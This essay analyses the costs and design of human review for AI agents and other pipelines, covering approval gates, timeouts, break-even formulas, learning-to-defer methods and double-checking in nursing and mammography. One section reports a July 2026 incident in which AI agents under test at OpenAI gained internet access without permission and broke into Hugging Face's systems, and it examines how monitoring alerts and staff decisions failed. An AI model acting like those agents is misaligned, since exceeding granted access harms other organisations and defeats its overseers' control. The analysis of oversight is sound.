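An approval gate prevents harm by holding each item until a reviewer approves it. This delays every item, including those without errors. According to Wang and colleagues, approval at run time is the only kind of control in their survey that pauses an agent for a human decision. Review after the action avoids the delay, but errors do harm until the reviewer finds them, and someone has to undo whatever the reviewer rejects.

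In the example pipeline, let *d* be the cost of delaying one item by a minute, *r* the harm that an active error does per minute, *U* the cost of undoing an action, and *T* the average latency in minutes. The 6 errors that reviewers miss each day do the same harm under either arrangement. Reviewing afterwards is therefore cheaper when

14 · *r* · *T* + 113 · *U* < 2,000 · *d* · *T*

When undoing an action is free, holding every item is worthwhile only if an active error does harm at more than 143 times the rate at which delay costs money. Undoing is rarely free, though, and 99 of the 113 rejected items were sound. The formula also holds only if harm builds up steadily. An email with confidential data does most of its harm as soon as someone reads it, so reviewing it afterwards would achieve little.

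The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sends every irreversible action to a person, however confident the agent is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse categories of reversibility and damage block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain. Designers should record how long each action stays reversible. If someone can undo an action for only 30 minutes, a review 9 minutes later might work, but a review the next morning would not.

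Software can make waiting for approval less disruptive. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for connecting agents to business software in which the agent receives a reference number for the pending approval and can carry on with other tasks. The system saves the proposed action with all its parameters and runs exactly that version if the approver agrees. This prevents the action from changing during the wait, but the circumstances can still change. A payment that was correct in the morning may be a duplicate by the afternoon, and the system could still make it unless it checks again first.

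### When nobody answers

If a reviewer doesn't answer a request, the system can take the action, cancel it, keep holding it or pass the request to someone else. The table compares these defaults for the reviewer with 90 items a day. Under the first two, expired items leave the queue. In the last row, an item whose review has not begun after 15 minutes goes to a colleague who is free to start at once.

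| Default | Errors stopped | Sound items stopped | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed after 30 minutes | 63% | 4.5% | Errors go through unchecked |
| Cancel after 30 minutes | 73% | 14% | Users must resubmit sound work |
| Hold until someone answers | 70% | 5% | 37% of items take more than 30 minutes |
| Pass to a colleague after 15 minutes | 70% | 5% | A colleague must be on call |

Cancelling stops the most errors only because it stops more items overall, not because of anyone's judgement. About 13 of the items it stops each day are sound, compared with 4 or 5 under the other defaults.

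*SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents, pauses the agent until the user responds, however long that takes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, lets the organisation choose whether to cancel an action or keep holding it after a timeout. Neither cancelling nor holding is safe if inaction is harmful. For example, *UPA* suggests requiring human approval to permanently block a bank account. If the agent has found a thief using the account, an unanswered request leaves it open. Temporarily freezing the account while the request waits would be safer, because the bank can reverse a freeze.

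Passing items on looks best in the table, but it is easy to underestimate how much it demands of the colleague. They receive about 10 items a day, or half an hour of work, but have to be available all day to answer in time. A real colleague also needs time to understand the situation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends separately measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and how long they take to gain competent control, and recording what the agent does during the delay. An organisation that measured only acknowledgements could count someone as having taken over before they could make a sound decision.

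### Time limits in nuclear reliability analysis

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face the same problem when operators must respond to a fault before it damages the reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes one method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022). It calculates the probability that operators fail as

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t)

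where *P*c is the probability that they make a mistake even though they have enough time, and *P*t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The probability of success is (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t), which has the same form as the effective detection rate.

The NRC's method accounts for hurrying in the way it defines the two terms. *P*t is defined for operators working at their normal pace, and *P*c includes any increase in mistakes caused by time pressure. An analyst can therefore multiply the terms without claiming that time pressure has no effect on judgement, but must estimate *P*c for the time pressure the operators will face.

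To find *P*t, the analyst estimates probability distributions for the time required and the time available, then calculates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Most crews take close to the median time, but a few take much longer. The NRC therefore recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail.

The slow cases are easy to miss in an analysis that uses single numbers. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on this calculation, warns that single numbers can hide the risk from differences between crews. Suppose a response has a median time of 10 minutes and the time available is 30 minutes. Comparing the two numbers suggests no problem. But if the time required is lognormal and about two thirds of responses take between 5.5 and 18 minutes, 3.4% will be too late. If the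 time available also varies, with a median of 30 minutes and about two thirds of cases between 18 and 49 minutes, the figure rises to 8%. The NRC also notes that using a single value for the time available makes *P*t too low.

The operators also need time to act on their decision. *A time-dependent human reliability analysis for a PWR*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of a pressurized water reactor during shutdown, divides the available time into one phase for diagnosis and one for the recovery action. In that study, a loss of cooling followed by the operators' failure to respond contributed most to the risk of core damage. The time allowed for a review step needs to be divided the same way. If shutting down a fleet of agents takes 10 minutes, a reviewer with a 30-minute limit has 20 minutes to decide.

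These methods have been used for a long time, but the evidence for them is uneven. Older ones, called time-reliability correlations, estimate the probability of failure directly from the time available. *Evaluation of New Developments in Cognitive Error Modeling and Quantification* (1996) found that newer versions were only partly better, mainly because they used more data from simulators. Data are easier to gather for review steps, because a pipeline can record thousands of response times under ordinary conditions. The time available is harder to measure, because an organisation may not know when harm becomes irreversible until after an incident.

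### Alerts and decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's account, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), gives dates for the main alerts and the staff's decisions.

| Date | Event | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff advise, after an investigation, that the test run need not stop |
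| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal service | Responders take the service offline that day, and tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI is unaware of the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigate and find evidence of a link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The first alert came two weeks before the intrusion, so the reviewers had plenty of time. They correctly traced the activity to a test run but judged that the run could continue. In the terms used here, this was a missed error, and a faster review would have produced the same wrong decision sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already seen agents gain internet access without permission about a month before the June alert.

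The response on 5 July was quick but did not solve the whole problem. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. The decision to restart was also a judgement, based on an incomplete understanding of what had gone wrong. Stopping the June run might likewise have only postponed the intrusion if similar tests had followed. OpenAI itself concludes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

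The failure in mid-July was slow detection. The intrusion had been over for six days by the time of the 19 July alert, so no decision could have prevented it. Staff then found the link in about a day, a short response time when measured from the alert. An organisation should therefore also record how long a problem existed before anyone received it for review.

OpenAI's plan of action addresses both kinds of failure. OpenAI now aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. It expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion, but an earlier page helps only if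 the people who receive it make the right decision.

The rule on pausing could have mattered more on 27 June, when staff confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue. The new rule requires staff to pause a run if they are unsure, at least for alerts severe enough to page someone. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's wording, the paged teams carry it out. At the time of the report, the company was still building a system to end tests when nobody responds, so an unanswered page could leave a test running.

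## What a review costs and which items are worth reviewing

Even an accurate, timely review can cost more than the errors it stops. The organisation pays reviewers for their time, items wait for review, reviewers reject some sound work, and returned items need rework. Every review takes time and delays the item, but only the few that catch an error benefit the organisation.

### The break-even condition

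Let *c* be the cost of one review, *F* the cost of a false rejection and *K* the loss from an escaped error. Someone has to correct an error no matter who finds it, so *K* includes only the loss beyond the cost of correcting it at review.

An item contains an error with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches that error with probability *h*, so a review prevents an average loss of *phK*. The review always costs *c*. It costs another *F* if the reviewer rejects a sound item, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Review therefore breaks even when

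*p* · *h* · *K* = *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *F*

and reviewing every item pays if *K* is higher than this.

Suppose a review in the example pipeline costs $3 (3 minutes at $60 an hour) and a false rejection costs $20. The right side is then $3.99, so *K* must exceed about $570. The daily totals give the same answer. The organisation spends $6,000 on reviews and $1,980 on 99 false rejections to stop 14 errors, or $570 for each error stopped.

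| Change to the example | Break-even loss per escaped error |
|---|---|
| None | $570 |
| The employer pays for 8 hours a day, of which 5 go to reviewing | $830 |
| A false rejection costs $100 instead of $20 | $1,140 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, like Anthropic's testers | $2,930 |
| Prevalence falls to 0.1% | $5,710 |

The 13.6% row assumes that reviewers still reject 5% of sound items. Even if they rejected none, the break-even loss would be about $2,200. A team that assumes a detection rate of 0.70 without testing it could therefore lose money by reviewing for any kind of error that costs between $570 and $2,200.

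Changing the reviewer's strictness would not lower the $570 break-even loss by much. For a reviewer of the same skill, it is about $730 at a false rejection rate of 1% and about $670 at 14%. Strictness matters more when errors are expensive. If an escaped error costs $2,000, moving from a 5% to a 14% false rejection rate saves the example pipeline about $2,900 a day, despite 178 more needless rejections.

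### Delay as a further cost

If each minute of delay costs *d* and the average latency is *T* minutes, the condition becomes

*p* · *h* · *K* = *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *F* + *d* · *T*

Suppose a minute of delay costs 10 cents per item. With 25 reviewers sharing a queue, latency is just over 3 minutes and the break-even loss rises only to about $615. With a single reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, latency is 30 minutes and the break-even loss is about $1,000.

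That calculation is for a decision to review everything. Adding one more item to a busy queue costs more, because it also delays other items. With the single reviewer at 90% utilisation, each extra item adds about 300 minutes of total delay, only 30 of which are its own. At 10 cents a minute, that is $30, ten times the cost of the reviewer's time. This cost is why congestion raises the threshold for checking in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Where a late rejection prevents nothing, *h* should also be the effective detection rate, which counts only errors caught in time.

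### What companies report paying

Published figures on the cost of review are scarce. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, make up 20% to 25%. The consultancy does not explain how it arrived at these figures. It adds that token costs are significant for work such as generating code, so the split would be different there.

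McKinsey also expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If the same share applied to the customer-service agent, one review would cost roughly 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for one run. Halving the number of reviews would save more than a third of the variable cost, while halving the price of tokens would save at most about an eighth. McKinsey therefore advises companies to reduce exceptions and simplify reviews before focusing on token prices. But its breakdown leaves out the losses from uncaught errors, so it doesn't show whether fewer reviews would be cheaper overall.

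### A rule for single items

Items differ in risk, so a pipeline does not have to review all of them or none. If a particular item has a chance *q* of containing an error, replacing *p* with *q* in the break-even condition and solving for *q* gives the rule to review it when

*q* > (*c* + *fF*) / (*hK* + *fF*)

For the example pipeline, the threshold is 0.29% if an escaped error costs $2,000, 1% if it costs $570, and 1.9% if it costs $300. At $300, reviewing everything would lose about $3,800 a day, but reviewing only the items with more than a 1.9% chance of error would still save money.

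The possible loss also varies between items. The table compares three made-up actions by an AI agent, with the example's values for everything else.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss if the error escapes | Loss a review prevents, on average | Cost of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a temporary folder | 5% | $20 | $0.70 | $3.95 |
| Paying a routine invoice | 1% | $800 | $5.60 | $3.99 |
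| Changing a production database | 0.1% | $100,000 | $70.00 | $4.00 |

A system that escalated only its least certain actions would send the folder to a person and run the database change without review, which is the worst of the three choices. The detection rate, *h*, can also vary. If reviewers cannot tell from the prompt what a database command will do, *h* is close to zero for that command and reviewing it is worth little, even when the stakes are high.

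The result can depend almost entirely on the assumed losses. In his simulation of a tiring reviewer, Turan set the loss from escalating a safe action at 1 and the loss from letting a forbidden one run at 50. With those values, escalating an otherwise safe action is worthwhile once the chance that it is forbidden exceeds 2%. This ratio partly explains why escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss when he assumed a perfect reviewer, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

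### Spreading or concentrating attention

The rule assumes that a reviewer is available for every item worth reviewing. Suppose instead that the example pipeline has only 10 reviewers, half the number it needs. They have 3,000 minutes a day for 2,000 items and can use that time in several ways. The table uses the residual-error curve, on which 3 minutes of review catch 70% of errors and 1.5 minutes catch about 52%, and a constant false rejection rate of 5%.

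| Policy | Errors caught, out of 20 | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All items for 1.5 minutes | 10.3 | 99 |
| A random half for 3 minutes | 7.0 | 50 |
| The riskiest half for 3 minutes, if it holds 80% of the errors | 11.2 | 49 |

Reviewing every item for 1.5 minutes catches more errors than reviewing a random half for 3 minutes each, because the first minutes of a review find the most errors. Reviewing the riskiest half for 3 minutes each catches even more, but only because the risk score is good. It catches more than reviewing every item when the riskiest half holds more than *h*(1.5) / *h*(3), or about 74%, of the errors, where *h*(*t*) is the share of errors a reviewer finds in *t* minutes per item.

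The choice therefore depends on how quickly reviewers find errors and how well the score ranks the items. If reviewers need the first minute to understand an item but still catch 70% of errors in 3 minutes, spreading review time across all the items catches about 6.5 errors, fewer than reviewing a random half. In that case, it is better to concentrate the time on fewer items, even if the score ranks them no better than chance.

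The organisation can also combine the two approaches. With the original curve, each doubling of an item's risk justifies one more minute of review. Items in the riskier half are four times as likely to contain an error as the rest, so the best split gives them 2.5 minutes each and the others half a minute. This catches 11.5 errors, compared with 11.2 when reviewers skip the safer half, but it also adds about 50 false rejections. At $20 per false rejection, the split is worthwhile only if an escaped error costs more than about $3,600.

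If reviewers ignored the safer half entirely, nobody would find out if the risk score stopped working, because they would never see the items it wrongly marked as safe. Checking a small random sample from that half would guard against this and take a modest amount of reviewers' time.

### How well agents rank their own errors

*READY or Not* provides evidence on how good such scores are. In its experiment, 16 agent systems answered questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer. Answers below a confidence threshold counted as going to a clinician and the rest went through unreviewed, so the reliability of the whole arrangement was

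share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

No clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where the lower confidence bound on reliability had to reach 76%.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher confidence 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% for guessing.

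Better ranking also made the outcome depend less on the reviewers' accuracy. Sonnet 5 would have met the target if at least 68% of reviewed cases ended up correct, while GPT-5.4 needed about 81%. GLM-5.2 missed the target, and even perfect reviewers could not have changed that, because it sent only 10.9% of cases to review.

The researchers warn that the amount of review needed to meet a single reliability target is a noisy measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the cases used to choose thresholds, and Qwen's confidence levels ranked its errors better, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. An agent that states only a few confidence levels offers few possible thresholds, and the nearest one for Qwen gave much more reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five levels and could meet the target only by sending every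 case to review.

These rankings are too weak to make concentrating an easy choice in the example pipeline. Suppose risk scores for erroneous and sound items follow normal curves of equal width. The riskiest half then holds 80% of the errors if the score ranks a random erroneous item above a random sound one about 73% of the time. Concentrating ties with spreading when that figure is about 68%. The 16 systems ranged from 56% to 71%, and only four reached about 68%. A score that also used the type of action or the amount of money involved might do better than stated confidence alone, and the clinical questions may have been unusually hard to judge.

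### Learning to defer

A risk score estimates how likely the machine is to be wrong, but the value of a review also depends on how likely the reviewer is to be right. Learning to defer, the approach behind Zhang and colleagues' FALCON, trains a model to use both likelihoods when choosing which items to hand to a reviewer.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Early methods set a fixed cost for declining and assumed that a person would then give the right answer at once. That assumption means *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, which reduces the rule for single items to *q* > *c*/*K*. In the example pipeline with *K* = $570, this lowers the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%, so the system would send reviewers many items not worth reviewing.

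Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that these methods ignored the person's own errors. They proposed that the system hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the machine. For example, if a machine reads the total on a blurred invoice with 60% confidence, and a reviewer would read it correctly only 55% of the time, the machine should keep the case. It should hand over a sarcastic post that it classifies with 90% confidence if moderators get such posts right 97% of the time.

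Most of these methods still placed no limit on how much work a person could receive. If one reviewer were better than the machine and every colleague on all items, the system would send everything to that reviewer. Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, adds capacity limits in three steps:

- A classifier estimates how likely each item is to be fraudulent, or to belong to whatever class matters.
- A second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about that item, based on the reviewer's past decisions.
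- A solver assigns a whole batch of items at once, so that the expected number of correct decisions is as high as possible and each reviewer receives a set number of items.

Assigning a batch of items to reviewers together can give a better result than assigning the items one by one. Suppose Ana and Ben can each review one more item. Ana would be right about item 1 with probability 0.95 and item 2 with probability 0.90, while Ben's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. If Ana gets item 1 because she is better at it, Ben gets item 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving item 1 to Ben and item 2 to Ana raises it to 1.80.

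DeCCaF gives more weight in training to mistakes that cost more. An organisation can change the capacity limits every day without retraining the system, to allow for reviewers' holidays and shifts. Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately from the rule for handing cases to reviewers. Some other methods train the two together so that the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep, but it then performs worst on the cases it would have to decide if reviewers were absent.

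In tests on applications for bank accounts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. In one scenario, a false alarm cost about 6% as much as a missed fraud. Wrong decisions per 100 alerts then cost as much as 3.40 missed frauds with DeCCaF, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 with random assignment to this team and 4.58 with the classifier alone. Random assignment thus achieved about half of DeCCaF's saving over the classifier in that scenario. In one of the six scenarios, DeCCaF was not clearly better than random assignment.

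The nine fraud analysts in these tests were simulated, and the applications were synthetic data modelled on real ones. In the scenarios where false alarms carried the smallest penalty, the models did worse than chance at ranking how likely the analysts were to be right. Real reviewers may be even harder to predict, because most companies have few past decisions for which they know the right answer. Alves and colleagues also point out that the system could give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse than a weaker colleague's. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's accuracy had changed.

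### Deferral with a queue

A fixed limit on the number of items reviewed still doesn't account for delay. Lykouris and Weng (2024) account for it in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* by making the decision to send a post to a reviewer depend on how many posts are already waiting. They note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month, so nearly all posts must go unreviewed.

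In their model, the AI sees only what type of post has arrived and immediately keeps or removes it. It then decides whether to admit the post to the review queue, and later which waiting post a reviewer should take next. A review reveals whether the post is harmful and reverses the AI's decision if it was wrong. Lykouris and Weng divide the loss into three parts:

- *Misclassification.* The AI may have too few reviewed examples to know whether posts of a given type are mostly harmful.
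- *Unreviewed posts.* Even an AI that knows this will be wrong about individual posts that differ from most of their type.
- *Delay.* A wrong decision on an admitted post does harm until the review takes place.

Suppose first that the AI already knows how harmful each type tends to be. It admits a post if

*β* · *r* · *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

where *r* is the expected loss per period if the AI has to guess, *ℓ* is the number of periods for which people will view the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant *β* sets how much a long queue counts against admission. Lykouris and Weng use 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest viewing period.

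For example, suppose that 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, that every mistake causes a loss of 1 per period, and that people view both for 1,000 periods. The expected loss from the AI's best guess is 0.5 per period for a text post and 0.05 for a video, which it would remove. With two types, *β* is about 0.022. The system therefore admits a text post for review if no more than 11 text posts are waiting, but a video only if no more than one video is waiting. Because these limits apply to the queue, the system admits more posts when reviewers are keeping up and fewer when they fall behind.

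To choose the next post for review, the system multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. It takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result. For example, if 6 text posts and 10 videos are waiting and reviewers handle text twice as fast as video, the system takes the oldest text post.

Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to explain why reviewing every post or none fails. One post arrives in every period, the team can review half of them, and all posts are equally uncertain. If the loss from an unreviewed post is 1, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.5 per post. Leaving everything to the AI gives an average loss of 1. Sending everything to reviewers gives at least 0.67, even though the team is always busy, because the queue keeps growing until users have finished viewing most posts before anyone reviews them. A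 fixed confidence threshold does not solve the problem, because the mix of posts and the number of reviewers change over time. With the queue-based rule, the gap between the policy's loss and the lowest possible loss grows with the square root of the viewing period, instead of in proportion to it.

The rule needs an addition when the AI must learn which types of post are harmful, because it learns only from posts that people have reviewed. In another of Lykouris and Weng's examples, text posts always have the longer queue, so reviewers never reach a video. The AI starts with no data on videos, treats them as harmless and keeps them all, although 95% are harmful. The solution is to add some posts to the review queue just to learn whether they are harmful, and to review them first, with at most one such post waiting at any time. A review that catches no error can still be worthwhile if it improves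 later decisions.

The model's biggest weakness as a description of real review is that its reviewers are never wrong. If reviewers had the example reviewer's error rates and their verdicts replaced the AI's, they would make 0.175 mistakes per text post, compared with 0.5 for the AI alone. They would make about 0.29 mistakes per video, nearly six times as many as an AI that removed every video. Real reviewers would probably reject more videos once they noticed how many were harmful, so the difference would be smaller. But a queue-based rule for human reviewers should still estimate how much a review would reduce the loss, as learning to defer does, rather than assume the review would eliminate it.

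### Reviews kept for accountability

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. He thinks the amount of review should depend on the risk to the customer, the sum involved, how uncertain the decision is and whether anyone can reverse it. He also thinks a bank should be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls.

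The objection is correct that review has benefits besides catching errors. A bank may need to show a regulator or a customer that a named person considered a rejected loan application. Where the law requires a person to confirm a decision, as the EU's AI Act does for remote biometric identification, an organisation can use the break-even condition to help decide how to organise the review, but not whether to have one.

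The condition can still be used to work out how much accountability must be worth to justify review. Suppose that an escaped error in the example pipeline costs only $200. Each review then prevents an average loss of $1.40 and costs $3.99, so reviewing all 2,000 items costs the organisation $5,180 a day more than it saves. That is a reasonable expense if accountability is worth at least $2.59 per item. If the purpose is to satisfy an auditor that someone is watching the system, checking a random tenth of the items would cost about $800 a day and might do just as well. If each customer is entitled to a decision by a person, neither checking a sample nor spending only a few seconds on every item would be enough.

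## How much a second check adds

An organisation that finds one review too weak can have a second person check the same items. Suppose both reviewers have the example pipeline's detection rate of 0.70 and false rejection rate of 0.05, and either can reject an item. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same error with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so escaped errors fall from 6 a day to 1.8. The chance that at least one reviewer rejects a sound item is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so false rejections rise from 99 a day to 193.

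The second reviewer needs to look only at the 1,887 items that the first one approved. At $3 per review and $20 per false rejection, this costs about $7,500 a day and stops another 4.2 errors, or about $1,800 per error. That is about three times the first review's $570 per error, because the first review has already removed most of the errors.

The organisation can also combine the two verdicts in other ways.

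| Rule | Errors caught, out of 20 | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14 | 99 |
| Reject if either reviewer rejects | 18.2 | 193 |
| Reject only if both reject | 9.8 | 5 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 15.7 | 14 |

Requiring both reviewers to reject an item removes nearly all the needless rework but lets through half of the errors. If a third reviewer settles disagreements, the team catches more errors than one person does and rejects about a seventh as many sound items. This requires 2,000 second reviews and almost 200 third reviews a day. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is rarely true.

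### Five levels of dependence

*Dependence* is the tendency of two checks to miss the same errors. It enters the calculation through a conditional probability:

joint miss rate = (chance that the first check misses) × (chance that the second misses, given that the first missed)

The second reviewer will miss errors that got past the first at their ordinary miss rate if the two checks are independent, and at a higher rate if those errors also tend to fool the second reviewer.

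Engineers who assess nuclear power plants often use five levels of dependence from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas, in which *k* is the miss rate of the second check on its own. The table applies them to two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors. The last column assumes the second reviewer still rejects 5% of the sound items.

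| Dependence | Second check misses, given a first miss | With *k* = 0.30 | Both miss | Cost per further error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.30 | 9% | $1,800 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.335 | 10% | $1,900 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.40 | 12% | $2,100 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.65 | 19.5% | $3,600 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 30% | No further errors stopped |

Each formula has the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This is equivalent to assuming that the second reviewer always repeats the first one's miss in a share *a* of cases and checks normally, with miss rate *k*, in the rest.

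Dependence between two checks raises their joint miss rate by the largest factor when both checks are good. Two reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would both miss the same error one time in 10,000 if they were independent. With low dependence the rate would be about one in 1,700, and with high dependence about one in 200. A designer who multiplies the two miss rates can therefore underestimate the joint rate by a factor of 50.

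According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented technical basis for the weights and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of students operating a simulated reactor during start-up. In eight pairs of actions, it ranged from about 20% to 100%, above the handbook's moderate level every time. But each estimate depends on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the list includes only pairs that failed together at least once. The same person also performed both actions in each pair, and one person may carry a misunderstanding from one action to the next more easily than two people would share it.

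A second reviewer should also do better than one stricter reviewer. If the example reviewer lowered the cut-off until false rejections reached 9.75%, the detection rate would rise to 81%. Two independent reviewers with the same combined false rejection rate catch 91%. With high dependence for both misses and false rejections, the pair catches 80.5% of errors and rejects 7.4% of sound items. One stricter reviewer with that false rejection rate would catch about 76%, so the second person adds only four points for nearly twice the reviewing time.

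### Why two people miss the same errors

Reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. If each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious half of the errors and 50% of the subtle half, two reviewers will both miss 1% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones. That is 13% of all errors, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates of 30% would give 9%.

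Misleading or missing evidence has a stronger effect. On the residual-error curve, where a fifth of the errors are impossible for any reviewer to catch, two people who each review for 3 minutes together miss 21% of all errors, slightly more than the handbook's high level implies. One person reviewing for 6 minutes would also miss 21%, so on this curve a second person adds exactly as much as another 3 minutes from the first.

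Reviewers with the same training can miss the same error, even when it is plainly visible in the item. If two reviewers learned the same mistaken tax rule, both will approve the same wrong totals, however carefully they read. Changing the method can reduce repeated slips even when the same person does both checks. Someone who adds a column of figures downwards twice may misread the same digit both times, but is more likely to notice the mistake if they add upwards the second time.

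Contact between the reviewers creates another kind of dependence. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved an item has reason to expect it to be sound, and may look for confirmation. This expectation is partly justified, because the first review in the example pipeline cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.3%. By the rule for the best cut-off, a second reviewer who minimises cost would be less strict than the first. A manager who wants both to be equally strict has to ask for it explicitly.

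Reviewers can also rely on each other to do the work, which can make two checks worse than one. Suppose a reviewer who reads every item misses 30% of errors. If two such reviewers each approve half of the items unread, expecting the other to check them, each catches 35% of errors. Even if they skip items independently, together they miss 42%. With independent skipping, the pair does better than one reviewer who reads everything only if each reads at least 65% of the items.

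### Double-checking medication

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine before a patient receives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order without first seeing or repeating the colleague's check. In a *primed* check, something the first nurse says or does influences the second, such as reading out the expected dose.

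In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, did not significantly reduce errors compared with a single nurse's check. Westbrook and colleagues put the average double check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

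On the handbook's scale, a second check with no benefit has complete dependence on the first. But the first nurse may also have been less careful because a second check was coming, and the data cannot separate the two effects. Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked without being required to. These nurses may have asked a colleague to check because they had a specific doubt, which would give the colleague a reason to look closely. Or they may have been more careful to begin with.

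Randomised trials avoid that problem, but few exist. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, another systematic review, found 13 studies of very uneven quality, three of them randomised. In an older randomised trial in a clinical setting, double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. This 29% reduction is well below the 70% that an independent second reviewer achieves in the example pipeline. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted errors in a simulated patient's care and found that pairs of nurses identified more of them than nurses working alone.

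The case for full independence therefore relies more on probability theory than on measurements of nurses. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a simulation trial with 82 nurses, started with no empirical evidence that independent double-checking detects more errors than a single nurse does. The theory is still a good reason to avoid priming, which takes as much nursing time as an independent check but makes the second nurse less likely to notice a mistake.

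### Double reading of mammograms

Two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram in Swedish breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial compared this with AI-supported reading among about 106,000 women. The AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If every reading counts equally, this means about 88% of the examinations were read by only one radiologist.

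Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
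|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who are cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

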